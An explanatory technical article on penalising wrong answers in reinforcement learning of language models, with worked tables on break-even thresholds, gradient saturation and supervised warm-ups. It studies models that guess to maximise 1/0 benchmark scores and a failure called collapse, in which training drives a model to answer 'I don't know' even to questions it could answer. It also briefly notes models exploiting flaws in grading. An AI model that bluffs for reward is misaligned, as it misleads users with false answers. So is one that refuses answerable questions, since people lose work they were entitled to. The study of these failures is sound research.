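# Reward Penalties for Wrong Answers in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

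## What does a penalty for wrong answers ask a model to do?

A language model is a computer program that continues a text, called the prompt, word by word, drawing each word from probabilities it has learned from a very large body of writing. When the prompt is a question about an obscure birthday or a long calculation, the continuation often reads well but is false. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, and reward penalties for wrong answers are one way to reduce them. In a late phase of training, a grading program scores the model's responses. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention (a response that declines to answer, such as "I don't know") earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ (lambda) points, where λ is a positive number that the developer picks. Developers hope the model learns to answer when it is likely to be right and to abstain otherwise.

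### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how this works for language models. The model samples a complete response to a prompt from a fixed dataset, and a grader gives the whole response a single number, the reward. The episode then ends, and the response does not affect which prompt comes next. For mathematics problems, or factual questions with a reference answer, the grader can be a program that checks the final answer. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Training starts from a base model, which already writes fluently and can answer many questions.

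The reward reaches the model through its probabilities. At any moment the model assigns some probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x, and this assignment is its policy. A policy gradient method estimates, from a batch of sampled responses, which small change to the model's parameters would raise the expected reward fastest:

change in parameters ∝ average of A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

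The factor ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make response y more probable. The factor A, the advantage, measures how much better or worse y scored than some baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and the size of the advantage scales the step. A response that is never sampled contributes nothing to this average. Because the model uses the same parameters for every question, a step computed on one question can change its behavior on others.

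A model that chases reward without restraint can move far from its base version and exploit flaws in the grading, so developers often add a KL anchor, a charge for moving away. The training objective then becomes

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL compares the two models on responses that the current one produces. For each response it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the current probability and the base model's probability, and it averages these. The result is zero when the two models agree. A larger β holds the model closer to its starting point. Lambert notes that the anchor has become less common in training with verifiable rewards, and that many developers of reasoning models switch it off.

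The advantage needs a baseline, and two methods of computing it matter most for penalty training. Both sample several responses to the same question and compare their rewards. The leave-one-out method, introduced by Kool and colleagues in 2019, subtracts the mean reward of the other responses from each response's reward. Because the baseline excludes the response's own reward, the gradient estimate remains unbiased. *Back to Basics* (2024) tested this method on language models. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the DeepSeekMath project, subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

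Suppose the penalty is λ = 3 and the model responds to one question four times, with one correct answer, one wrong answer and two abstentions.

| Response | Reward | Advantage, leave-one-out | Advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Abstention | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Wrong answer | −3 | −3.33 | −1.67 |

The abstentions received zero reward, but both recipes make them more probable because the wrong answer brings the group's average reward below zero. In this example, the GRPO column is the leave-one-out column divided by two. The divisor varies with the make-up of the group, which changes how much the chosen penalty affects the update.

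### Why guessing pays when only correct answers score

Most training with verifiable rewards has no penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1, and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. Let q be the correctness probability of a question, the chance that the model's answer is right if it answers. Answering then earns q on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never earns less on average than abstaining, and it earns more whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, a model that guesses a random date for an unknown birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so its average reward is about 1/365.

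In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) base their explanation of hallucination on this incentive. They first argue that ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces false statements even if the text contains no errors. The clearest case is facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the resulting model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training ought to remove these errors, but in their view it doesn't remove all of them because developers judge models by benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

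They also prove a slightly stronger version of the claim about guessing. If a test-taker knows that the grading is 1/0 but does not know the answer, abstaining is strictly worse than giving the best available guess, whatever the test-taker believes. Some response on the finite list of plausible ones must be correct, so the test-taker's probabilities of correctness across that list add up to at least 1, and at least one response has a positive chance of being correct. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer with factual mistakes.

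In this argument, benchmarks affect models' behavior indirectly, through developers' decisions about data, methods and which model to release. A 1/0 reward in reinforcement learning affects behavior directly, because the score is the training signal.

Their main illustration uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with a single undisputed answer each. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, designed it so that a grader sorts each response into correct, incorrect or not attempted. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, the company set two of its models side by side:

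| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is more accurate than the model that abstains, but it makes nearly three times as many errors. Even a very small penalty for errors, any λ above about 0.04, gives the model that abstains the higher score. At λ = 1, it scores −0.04 per question and o4-mini scores −0.51. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored 0, which is better than either model.

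The cautious model's lower accuracy came from guessing less often, and probably not from knowing less. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA again, first without comment and then with an instruction that only correct answers count and the model should make its best guess. Without the instruction, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of questions and got 16.0% right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. With it, GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

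Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, because mistakes lose t/(1 − t) points, correct answers earn 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, a target of 75% to a penalty of 3 and a target of 90% to a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% target, which the 2026 version corrects.) Hallucination research had already used penalties for errors, but stating them was mostly new. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does best under a mild penalty and one that abstains often does best under a harsh penalty, so no model is best overall. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can be best at every setting, by guessing freely when there is no penalty and abstaining more when the penalty is high. Kalai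 and colleagues call this ability behavioral calibration, and it can be tested without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers is not enough to make it abstain as often as it should. In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. All four abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 each still gave so many wrong answers that its average score was negative, lower than if it had abstained on every question. Developers who want a model to account for the penalty therefore have reason to train it on the penalty, and several groups have done so by using the scoring rule directly as the reward in reinforcement learning.

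### The three-way reward and its threshold

A reward that scores correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions differently is a three-way reward; many papers call it ternary. The basic version gives +1, −λ and 0. If the model answers a question with correctness probability q, it earns 1 with probability q and loses λ with probability 1 − q, so the expected reward of answering is

q · 1 − (1 − q) · λ = (1 + λ)q − λ

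Abstaining earns exactly 0. The two are equal when (1 + λ)q = λ, which gives the break-even threshold

t* = λ/(1 + λ)

When the probability q of being correct is above the threshold t*, answering earns more on average than abstaining, and below it answering earns less. The expected reward for answering is (1 + λ)(q − t*), so a larger penalty λ both raises the threshold and increases the expected gain or loss at a given distance from it.

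| Penalty λ | Break-even threshold t* | Expected reward of answering at q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | +0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
| 4.5 | 0.818 | −1.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

A question that the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly is worth attempting in the first two rows but not in the others. Raising λ increases the possible loss but not the possible gain, since a sure answer earns 1 whatever the penalty, while a hopeless one loses λ. At λ = 9, attempting a question with q = 0.8 loses one point on average, as much as a certain answer earns, even though q is only 0.1 below the threshold.

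C. K. Chow derived this rule in 1970 for pattern recognition systems, such as machines that read characters and may pass a doubtful one to a human. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes Chow's model, in which misclassifying and refusing to classify each have their own loss, and the best strategy refuses exactly when the expected loss from classifying exceeds the loss from refusing. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this formally, with a loss of 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The optimal classifier then rejects when its most probable class has a probability of at most 1 − c, and otherwise outputs that class. Multiplying these losses by 1 + λ and subtracting the results from 1 gives the three-way reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for an error and, if c = 1/(1 + λ), 0 for a rejection. The cutoff 1 − c is then λ/(1 + λ), which equals t*.

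Students know the rule from exams with negative marking. Kalai and colleagues mention India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, the AMC mathematics contests, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. If a five-option question gives one point for the right answer, deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one and gives nothing for a blank, then λ = 0.25 and the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or one in five. A blind guess therefore neither gains nor loses points on average. A student who can rule out one option has a one in four chance of being right and should guess, for an expected gain of about 0.06 points. If the deduction were a whole point, the threshold would be one half, and the student would have to narrow the choice to two options to break even by guessing.

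Some schemes pay partial credit for a blank. If abstaining earns r in place of 0, answering is better when (1 + λ)q − λ > r, and the threshold becomes

t* = (r + λ)/(1 + λ)

With λ = 1, for example, raising r from 0 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. With no penalty (λ = 0), the threshold equals the credit, so if a blank earns three quarters of a point, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being correct is above three quarters. If abstaining is penalized as much as an error (r = −λ), the threshold falls to zero and the full incentive to guess returns. If the credit is 1 or more, even a certain answer scores no better than abstaining.

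Giving credit for abstentions can be equivalent to penalizing errors. Rewards of 1, 0.75 and 0 for correct answers, abstentions and errors become 1, 0 and −3 if one subtracts 0.75 from each and multiplies by four. Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected reward, and Kalai and colleagues used the credit version in their experiment because they found it easier to explain. The conversion does matter in training with a KL anchor, because multiplying every reward by four without changing the KL coefficient β weakens the anchor as much as cutting β to a quarter of its value would.

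Wei and colleagues had already suggested the +1/0/−λ score as a summary measure for SimpleQA, because a model can raise the more familiar F-score by guessing. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. One more guess raises it on average when the chance of success exceeds half the current F-score, so a model at 40% gains from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. This threshold is lower for weaker models, whereas under a penalty it depends only on λ. The choice of measure also affects rankings. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on F-score by 38.4 to 35.0, but with a penalty of 1 it would have scored −22.6 points per hundred questions against Claude's −7.2.

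All of this assumes a policy that acts on the true q. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) point out that if such a model answers only questions with q above t*, its accuracy on those questions is at least t*. Its accuracy would usually be well above t*, since most of the questions it answers have q well above t*. They add that this describes idealized behavior and guarantees nothing about a trained model, which may misjudge its own reliability. In the older literature on pattern recognition, *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing image classification, similarly shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections once the estimated probabilities contain errors. A language model that treats its 60% answers as 90% answers will attempt them at λ = 3 and lose an average of 0.6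 points on each.

### Justified abstention and collapse

A model trained under a penalty will normally answer fewer questions than before, which is largely the purpose. Researchers call the share of questions a model answers its coverage. A drop in coverage is justified if the questions the model stops answering have a q below t*, because those answers would each have lost points on average and presumably would have misled users more often than the developer was ready to accept. In collapse, the probability of answering also falls towards zero on questions with q above t*, so the model withholds answers that are worth giving under the scoring rule. In the extreme case it abstains on everything. Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, objected in remarks reported by IBM Think that a model that says "I don't know" to every question is not very useful either.

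Neither coverage nor average reward is enough to tell the two apart. Suppose a training set has ten questions, five with q = 0.9 and five with q = 0.2, and the penalty is 3, so t* = 0.75. Answering an easy question earns 0.6 on average, and answering a hard one loses 2.2.

| Policy | Coverage | Average reward per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | −0.8 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 50% | +0.3 |
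| Abstain on everything | 0% | 0 |

A model that starts by answering every question and ends by answering none raises its average reward from −0.8 to 0. Anyone watching only the reward would see steady improvement, and most of the improvement possible, since the best policy earns only 0.3 more. To detect the collapse, one has to know that the model could still answer nine in ten of the easy questions correctly. One way to find out is to make it answer them and check the results.

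A model can treat questions differently only if it can detect a difference between them. If it could not tell the easy questions in the example from the hard ones, it would in effect face ten questions with an average q of 0.55, and at λ = 3 even a perfect reward maximizer would abstain on all of them. Abstaining on an easy question would then reflect poor self-knowledge and could hardly be blamed on training. A claim of collapse is strongest when the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones and still abstains on both.

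In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a rational agent from a gradient learner, meaning a model that policy gradient steps push little by little towards higher reward. By Chow's result, a rational agent who faces the payoffs +1, 0 and −λ answers exactly when q exceeds t*. They prove that under certain conditions a gradient learner ends up doing the opposite.

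The derivation of t* does not rule this out. For a single question, a model that answers with probability p has an expected reward of p · (1 + λ)(q − t*), which is linear in p. The best p is therefore 1 if q is above the threshold and 0 if it is below, and an ideal maximizer would adopt that value directly for each question separately. Training, however, starts from a base model with its own tendencies, takes small steps estimated from a handful of sampled responses, and changes parameters that affect every question. The derivation accounts for none of this, so it identifies the policy with the highest expected reward but does not show whether gradual training reaches it.

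## How does one training update change the probability of answering a question?

The simplest case is a single question with no others around it. Suppose the model answers it with probability p and abstains with probability 1 − p, and its answers are right with a fixed probability q. Training does not set p directly. It adjusts a number v, the logit, which can take any value, and the logistic function σ turns v into a probability:

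p = σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of 4.6 gives about 0.99. In a real model, a large network produces the logit, and p is the total probability of all responses that contain an answer.

### Direction and speed

The expected reward on this question is p · [(1 + λ)q − λ], and a policy gradient step moves v in proportion to its derivative. The derivative of σ(v) is p(1 − p), so

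change in v ∝ p(1 − p) · [(1 + λ)q − λ]

Che and colleagues build their analysis on this formula. The bracket is the expected reward of answering. It changes sign at the break-even threshold t*, so it sets the direction of the update. The factor p(1 − p) is never negative, so it affects only the speed. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p nears 0 or 1.

Both halves of that factor have a plain meaning. The model learns what answering earns only when it answers, which happens with probability p. Each answer it samples then moves the logit in proportion to 1 − p, because log p has little room left to change once p is close to 1. With a penalty of 3 and a step size of 1, a wrong answer lowers v by 1.5 if p is 0.5, but by only 0.03 if p is 0.99. If p is 0.01, a wrong answer would lower v by almost 3, but the model gives an answer only once in a hundred tries. (A baseline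 shifts some of the push onto the abstentions without changing the average.)

The table shows one average update, with a step size of 1, on a question with q = 0.6. The bracketed term is +0.2 at λ = 1 and −0.6 at λ = 3.

| Starting p | p(1 − p) | Change in v, λ = 1 | New p | Change in v, λ = 3 | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.050 | 0.5125 | −0.150 | 0.4626 |
| 0.88 | 0.1056 | +0.021 | 0.8822 | −0.063 | 0.8731 |
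| 0.99 | 0.0099 | +0.002 | 0.99002 | −0.006 | 0.98994 |

The higher penalty reverses the direction of the change in p in every row, but the size of the change depends on where p starts. The factor p(1 − p) applies twice because it affects both how far v moves and how far p moves with v. At λ = 3, one update lowers p by 0.037 from a start of 0.5 and by 0.00006 from a start of 0.99, a more than 600-fold difference. Repeated updates would lower p to 0.5 in about 19 steps from 0.88 and in about 180 steps from 0.99.

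A larger penalty strengthens an update only in proportion to the bracketed term. To make an update at p = 0.99 as strong as one at p = 0.5 with λ = 3, a developer would need a λ of about 39. Progress also slows as p approaches 0. Moving from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about another 180 updates, and moving from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about 1,500.

### Correct, wrong or abstain

Holding q fixed leaves out something that training can also do, which is to make the answers better. To include it, give the model a separate logit for each of three outcomes: the correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use a simple identity for the gradient in this setting:

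change in the logit of outcome a ∝ π(a) · [r(a) − mean reward]

Here π(a) is the current probability of outcome a, and r(a) is its reward. Each outcome's logit changes by the outcome's probability times its reward minus the average reward, π(a) × (r(a) − average reward).

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability 0.30, answers incorrectly with probability 0.69, and abstains with probability 0.01. Its mean reward is 0.30 − 0.69 = −0.39 at λ = 1 and 0.30 − 2.76 = −2.46 at λ = 4. The last two columns show the probabilities after a step of size 0.1.

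| Outcome | Start | Logit gradient, λ = 1 | Logit gradient, λ = 4 | After one step, λ = 1 | After one step, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | +0.417 | +1.038 | 0.318 | 0.346 |
| Wrong | 0.69 | −0.421 | −1.063 | 0.672 | 0.644 |
| Abstain | 0.01 | +0.004 | +0.025 | 0.0102 | 0.0104 |

At λ = 4, the reward for abstaining is 2.46 points above the average, but the update barely raises the probability of abstaining because that probability is only 0.01 to begin with. Under either penalty, about 99% of the probability that wrong answers lose goes to the correct answer. Quadrupling the penalty makes the update larger but hardly changes how that probability is divided.

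This model's answers are right about 30% of the time, far below the thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, so abstaining would be the best policy if q stayed fixed. The first updates instead improve the answer, which is a better outcome. If this continues until the mean reward turns positive, the updates switch from raising the abstention logit to lowering it.

This depends on the model already giving the correct answer some probability. If it never learned a person's birthday, it gives the correct date almost no probability, and when an update lowers the probability of one wrong date, most of that probability goes to other wrong dates. The two-way formula holds q fixed, so it describes questions on which training cannot improve the answer.

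The starting rate of abstention matters more here than the penalty. Suppose the same kind of model starts with probabilities of 0.15 for the correct answer, 0.35 for a wrong one and 0.50 for abstaining. At λ = 4, the gradients on the logits are +0.34, −0.96 and +0.63 respectively, and abstaining gains about 87% of the probability that wrong answers lose.

### Saturation

Researchers call the slowdown near 0 and 1 saturation. Mei and colleagues analyze it for a learner that has a separate logit for each option and uses the exact gradient, without sampling noise. This learner always reaches the best option eventually, but it can take a very long time because the gradient's guaranteed minimum size scales with the probability of that option.

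In one example, three options earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the learner starts with 94% of its probability on the worst. If it starts with 5% on the best option and 1% on the second best, it is close to the optimum after 100 updates. If those two percentages are swapped, probability first shifts to the second-best option, and the learner needs more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

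*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for language models. The expected gradient for a prompt is close to zero if the rewards of the model's responses have a small standard deviation, even if the average reward is poor. For example, with a penalty of λ for wrong answers, a model that answers a question 9,999 times in 10,000, always wrongly, receives −λ almost every time. It would receive 0 by abstaining, but its rewards vary so little that it gets almost no signal to change.

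They found many such prompts in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark. To check that unlucky sampling wasn't the only cause, they also trained small classifiers with exact gradients. They first trained the classifiers to spread their probability over several labels, then rewarded a label outside that set for some inputs. The classifiers improved very slowly on those inputs with reinforcement learning, but quickly with supervised training, in which the developer supplies the desired output.

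On NarrativeQA, a dataset of questions about stories, default reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.101. Every run with one of the usual remedies (a higher learning rate, more random sampling or an entropy bonus) did worse, but a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.537. An entropy bonus is an extra reward for spreading probability over many options. Mei and colleagues prove that it speeds up learning in their setting, where the options are few. Razin and colleagues argue that it is unlikely to push a language model towards useful texts, because the model can produce so many different ones.

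### The model has to sample an abstention first

Rare abstentions are even harder to learn in real training, which samples only a few responses per question. With eight responses to each question, a model that abstains 1% of the time produces at least one abstention for about 8% of questions. If it abstains 0.03% of the time, that falls to about one question in 400. For the other questions, no abstention receives a reward, so the probability of abstaining can rise only through the small share it gains when wrong answers lose probability.

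Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* when they trained Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable value for abstaining. They prompted the model to answer only if certain and otherwise to write "I Don't Know".

| Training on MATH | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
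|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.0% | 54.0% | 0.03% |
| Reinforcement learning only | −0.25 | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0.0% |
| Warm-up with random abstentions, then reinforcement learning | −0.5 | 35.0% | 26.0% | 39.0% |
| Warm-up with abstentions on missed questions, then reinforcement learning | −0.5 | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

The run without a warm-up resembles the worked example. Wrong answers fell by 20 percentage points, correct answers rose by 20, and abstentions disappeared. The test set had about 100 questions, so the figures are imprecise, but the contrast in abstention is too large to be chance.

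A prompt can fix the problem by making it easy to abstain. When Jha and colleagues listed "I don't know" as a fifth option on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, the same untrained model chose it 6.6% of the time. That was often enough for reinforcement learning to increase the rate, which rose to 78% with a reward of 0 for abstaining.

The other approach is a supervised warm-up, in which the model imitates examples of abstention before reinforcement learning begins. The developer supplies these examples, so the model doesn't have to sample an abstention itself. Imitating one lowers v in proportion to p, without the factor 1 − p. At p = 0.99 and the same step size, this changes v by −0.99, while the average reinforcement learning update at q = 0.6 and λ = 3 changes it by −0.006. A warm-up can therefore be short. In the NarrativeQA experiments by Razin and colleagues, a warm-up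 with 40% of the usual supervised steps on 1% of the labeled examples led to 96% of the reward reached with a full warm-up.

A warm-up can also make a model abstain too often. Jha and colleagues tried two versions. One replaced a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know", regardless of whether the model could answer those questions. The other did so only for questions the model had got wrong, and it worked worse. The model abstained on about 60% of questions, and reinforcement learning did not correct this. On the MATH questions it still attempted, it was right 39% of the time, down from 46% before any training. The model trained with random abstentions was right on 57% of its attempts.

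Developers can control the mix of examples. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a warm-up for a 3-billion-parameter model that uses roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, to avoid biasing the model toward answering or refusing. But a warm-up does not guarantee that a model will learn when to answer and when to refuse. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of models that search for information before answering, supervised training alone left the refusal rate at 10–13%. Models that then had reinforcement learning that included unanswerable questions stayed overconfident and still tried to answer them.

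### Penalties when the model cannot abstain

Many developers penalize wrong answers without letting the model abstain. The probability removed from a wrong answer must then go to other answers, and experiments on mathematics suggest that this often helps. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the two parts of the usual +1 or −1 reward separately. One version of training used only correct responses and made them more probable, while the other used only wrong responses and made them less probable.

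Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight responses per problem. Performance was measured by Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Training | Pass@1 on MATH | Pass@256 on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct responses only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% |

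A model that was never rewarded for correct answers improved its first-attempt accuracy almost as much as one trained with GRPO. It also kept the variety in its answers that lets it solve more problems when given many attempts.

Zhu and colleagues explain the update in terms of tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. Penalizing a token lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. If a wrong token has probability 0.6 and two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, the logits move by −0.24, +0.18 and +0.06. The alternatives that were already likely gain the most, so the method works best when the next most likely token is a good one. The penalty barely affects tokens that the model writes with near certainty. This saturation is useful because wrong solutions also contain ordinary words and grammar.

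With exact gradients, rewarding correct answers and penalizing wrong ones would give identical updates, since lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises that of correct ones by the same amount. The difference in results must come from practical features of training, such as the small number of samples per problem. Rewarding one sampled solution raises its probability and lowers that of all others, including other correct ones, whereas penalizing a wrong solution does not suppress the alternatives. However, Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are already strong at mathematics, and performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong responses alone. Adding back a reward of 0.1 for correct responses avoided the decline and raised Pass@1 to 76.6%.

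Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction*, vary the penalty from one wrong response to the next. They compare the response's current probability with its probability under the base model and take the logarithm of the ratio, c. A positive c means that training has made this error more likely. They then multiply the response's negative advantage by

1 + α · log(1 + e^c)

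They set α = 1, which makes the multiplier 3.13 for an error with c = 2, 1.69 for an error whose probability has not changed, and 1.05 for an error with c = −3, which the model is already becoming less likely to produce. They trained three models on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, with stronger penalties | Pass@32, base model | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, with stronger penalties |
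|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.4% | 74.2% | 93.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.4% | 70.1% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 91.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9% | 54.1% | 84.8% | 79.3% | 81.5% |

With 32 attempts, the method scores 2 to 3 points higher than GRPO, averaged over five training runs. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 harder problems, the gains range from 1.2 to 2.7 points. For Llama, the method recovers only part of what GRPO loses compared with the base model.

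It is less clear that the gains come from singling out overconfident errors. In practice, Xu and colleagues divide c by the length of the response. A 500-token solution that has become a thousand times more probable then gets a multiplier of 1.70, compared with 1.69 for one whose probability has not changed. The method may therefore act largely as a heavier penalty on every error. In one comparison, however, a variant that adds to the penalty only when c is positive still raised Pass@32 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 91.3% to 93.1%, which suggests that singling out overconfident errors does help.

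### Separate questions settle near the break-even rule

When abstention is available, the single-question formula also shows what happens over a long training run. Suppose each question has its own logit, so that an update on one leaves the others alone, and add a KL anchor of strength β that pulls the logit back towards its base value v₀. Che and colleagues show that the average update becomes

change in v ∝ p(1 − p) · [(1 + λ)q − λ − β(v − v₀)]

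The movement stops when the reward's push and the anchor's pull are equal, at

v = v₀ + [(1 + λ)q − λ]/β

The factor p(1 − p) multiplies both forces, so it affects how fast the logit moves but not where it settles. (The same shared factor can make the anchor useless once questions influence one another.)

Suppose λ = 3, the base model answers with probability 0.88 (log-odds v₀ ≈ 2), and the anchor to the base model is fairly strong, at β = 0.1. A question with q = 0.9 then settles at v = 8, where the model practically always answers, and one with q = 0.6 settles at v = −4, where it answers about 2% of the time. The model makes mistakes only just below the threshold of q = 0.75, where abstaining would earn more reward on average but the anchor keeps it answering more than half the time. At q = 0.72, for example, it still answers 69% of the time. This band of mistakes runs from q = 0.70 to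 0.75 with β = 0.1, and shrinks to between 0.7495 and 0.75 with β = 0.001.

Saturation can make the final value very slow to reach, but whether p ends up above or below one half matters most, and a logit that starts at 2 can cross that point quickly. Che and colleagues checked the end state for a simulated set of questions with λ = 4.5 and β = 0.001. The model answered 25.9% of them, the same share as under the break-even rule, even though answering every question would have lost points on average. It still answered every question with q above the threshold because losses on hard questions could not change the logits of easy ones. In a language model, those losses can affect easy questions because all questions share the same parameters.

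## How do the base model's confidence and the penalty's size set the early direction of training?

A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one question also changes the probability that it answers others. Training on a question about rivers, for example, may mostly affect other geography questions. The effect can also be broader, because "I don't know" is much the same response whatever the question, and an update that makes it more likely for one question tends to make it more likely for all of them.

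The simplest way to represent the general part is to give every question's logit a common component c:

v_i = c + u_i

Here u_i belongs to question i alone. Che and colleagues use a common term of this kind in their analysis. Its gradient is the average of the single-question gradients:

change in c ∝ average of p_i(1 − p_i) · [(1 + λ)q_i − λ]

This average is the shared push. When it is negative, the model becomes less likely to answer any given question, including those worth answering. The shared push is only one part of a real update, because other parameters let the model treat easy and hard questions differently. It matters most early in training, before the model has learned to distinguish the two kinds.

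### When answering everything loses reward

Suppose the base model answers every question with the same probability p. The factor p(1 − p) is then the same throughout and cannot affect the sign of the average. The sign depends only on the average correctness probability, q̄:

(1 + λ)q̄ − λ

This is also the average reward per question of a model that answers everything, which Che and colleagues call blanket answering. It loses reward when (1 + λ)q̄ is less than λ, which is the same as

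q̄ < t*, or λ > q̄/(1 − q̄)

Here the usual threshold t* applies to q̄, the average probability of correctness across the whole training set. The shared push is the same as it would be if the set were a single question with correctness probability q̄.

If 80% of the questions in a training set are hard, with q = 0.25, and 20% are easy, with q = 0.95, the average q is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.39. The break-even penalty is then 0.39/0.61, or about 0.64.

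| Penalty λ | Threshold t* | Reward for answering a hard question | Reward for answering an easy question | Average over the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | −0.125 | +0.925 | +0.085 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.9 | −0.22 |
| 4.5 | 0.818 | −3.125 | +0.725 | −2.355 |

The easy questions contribute roughly the same amount in every row, while the loss from the hard questions grows 25-fold from the first row to the last.

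In all three rows, the best policy is still to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. This holds for any penalty between 1/3 and 19, because those penalties put the threshold between 0.25 and 0.95. The shared push cannot produce this policy by itself because it moves the logits of both groups in the same direction. At λ = 0.5 it makes the model more likely to answer the hard questions, and above λ = 0.64 it makes the model less likely to answer the easy ones.

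Suppose the model starts at p = 0.5 on every question, with λ = 4.5 and a step size of 1. If an easy question has its own separate logit, one update raises that logit by 0.18, which brings p to 0.545. If the update moves the common component instead, every logit falls by 0.59, and the probability of answering an easy question drops to 0.36.

Che and colleagues list this loss from answering every question as one of the necessary conditions for collapse, and their simulation results are consistent with this. In one simulation, half the questions had q = 0.9 and half had q = 0.2, so the average was 0.55 and the break-even penalty was 1.22. Training reached the best policy with a penalty of 1, but with a penalty of 4.5 the trained model abstained on every question.

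### Questions the base model is undecided about

Real base models answer some questions more readily than others. The confidence profile is how the probability of answering, p, varies with q across the training questions. It determines how much each question counts, because the average weights each question by p(1 − p). A question that the model answers half the time counts about as much as 25 questions that it answers 99% or 1% of the time.

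The early shared push is therefore negative when the average of q across questions, weighted by p(1 − p), is below t*. The next table applies this rule to three base models on the same 80/20 question set at λ = 1.

| Base model | p on hard questions | p on easy questions | Push from hard questions | Push from easy questions | Shared push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers nearly everything | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.002 |
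| Undecided on hard questions | 0.50 | 0.99 | −0.100 | +0.002 | −0.098 |
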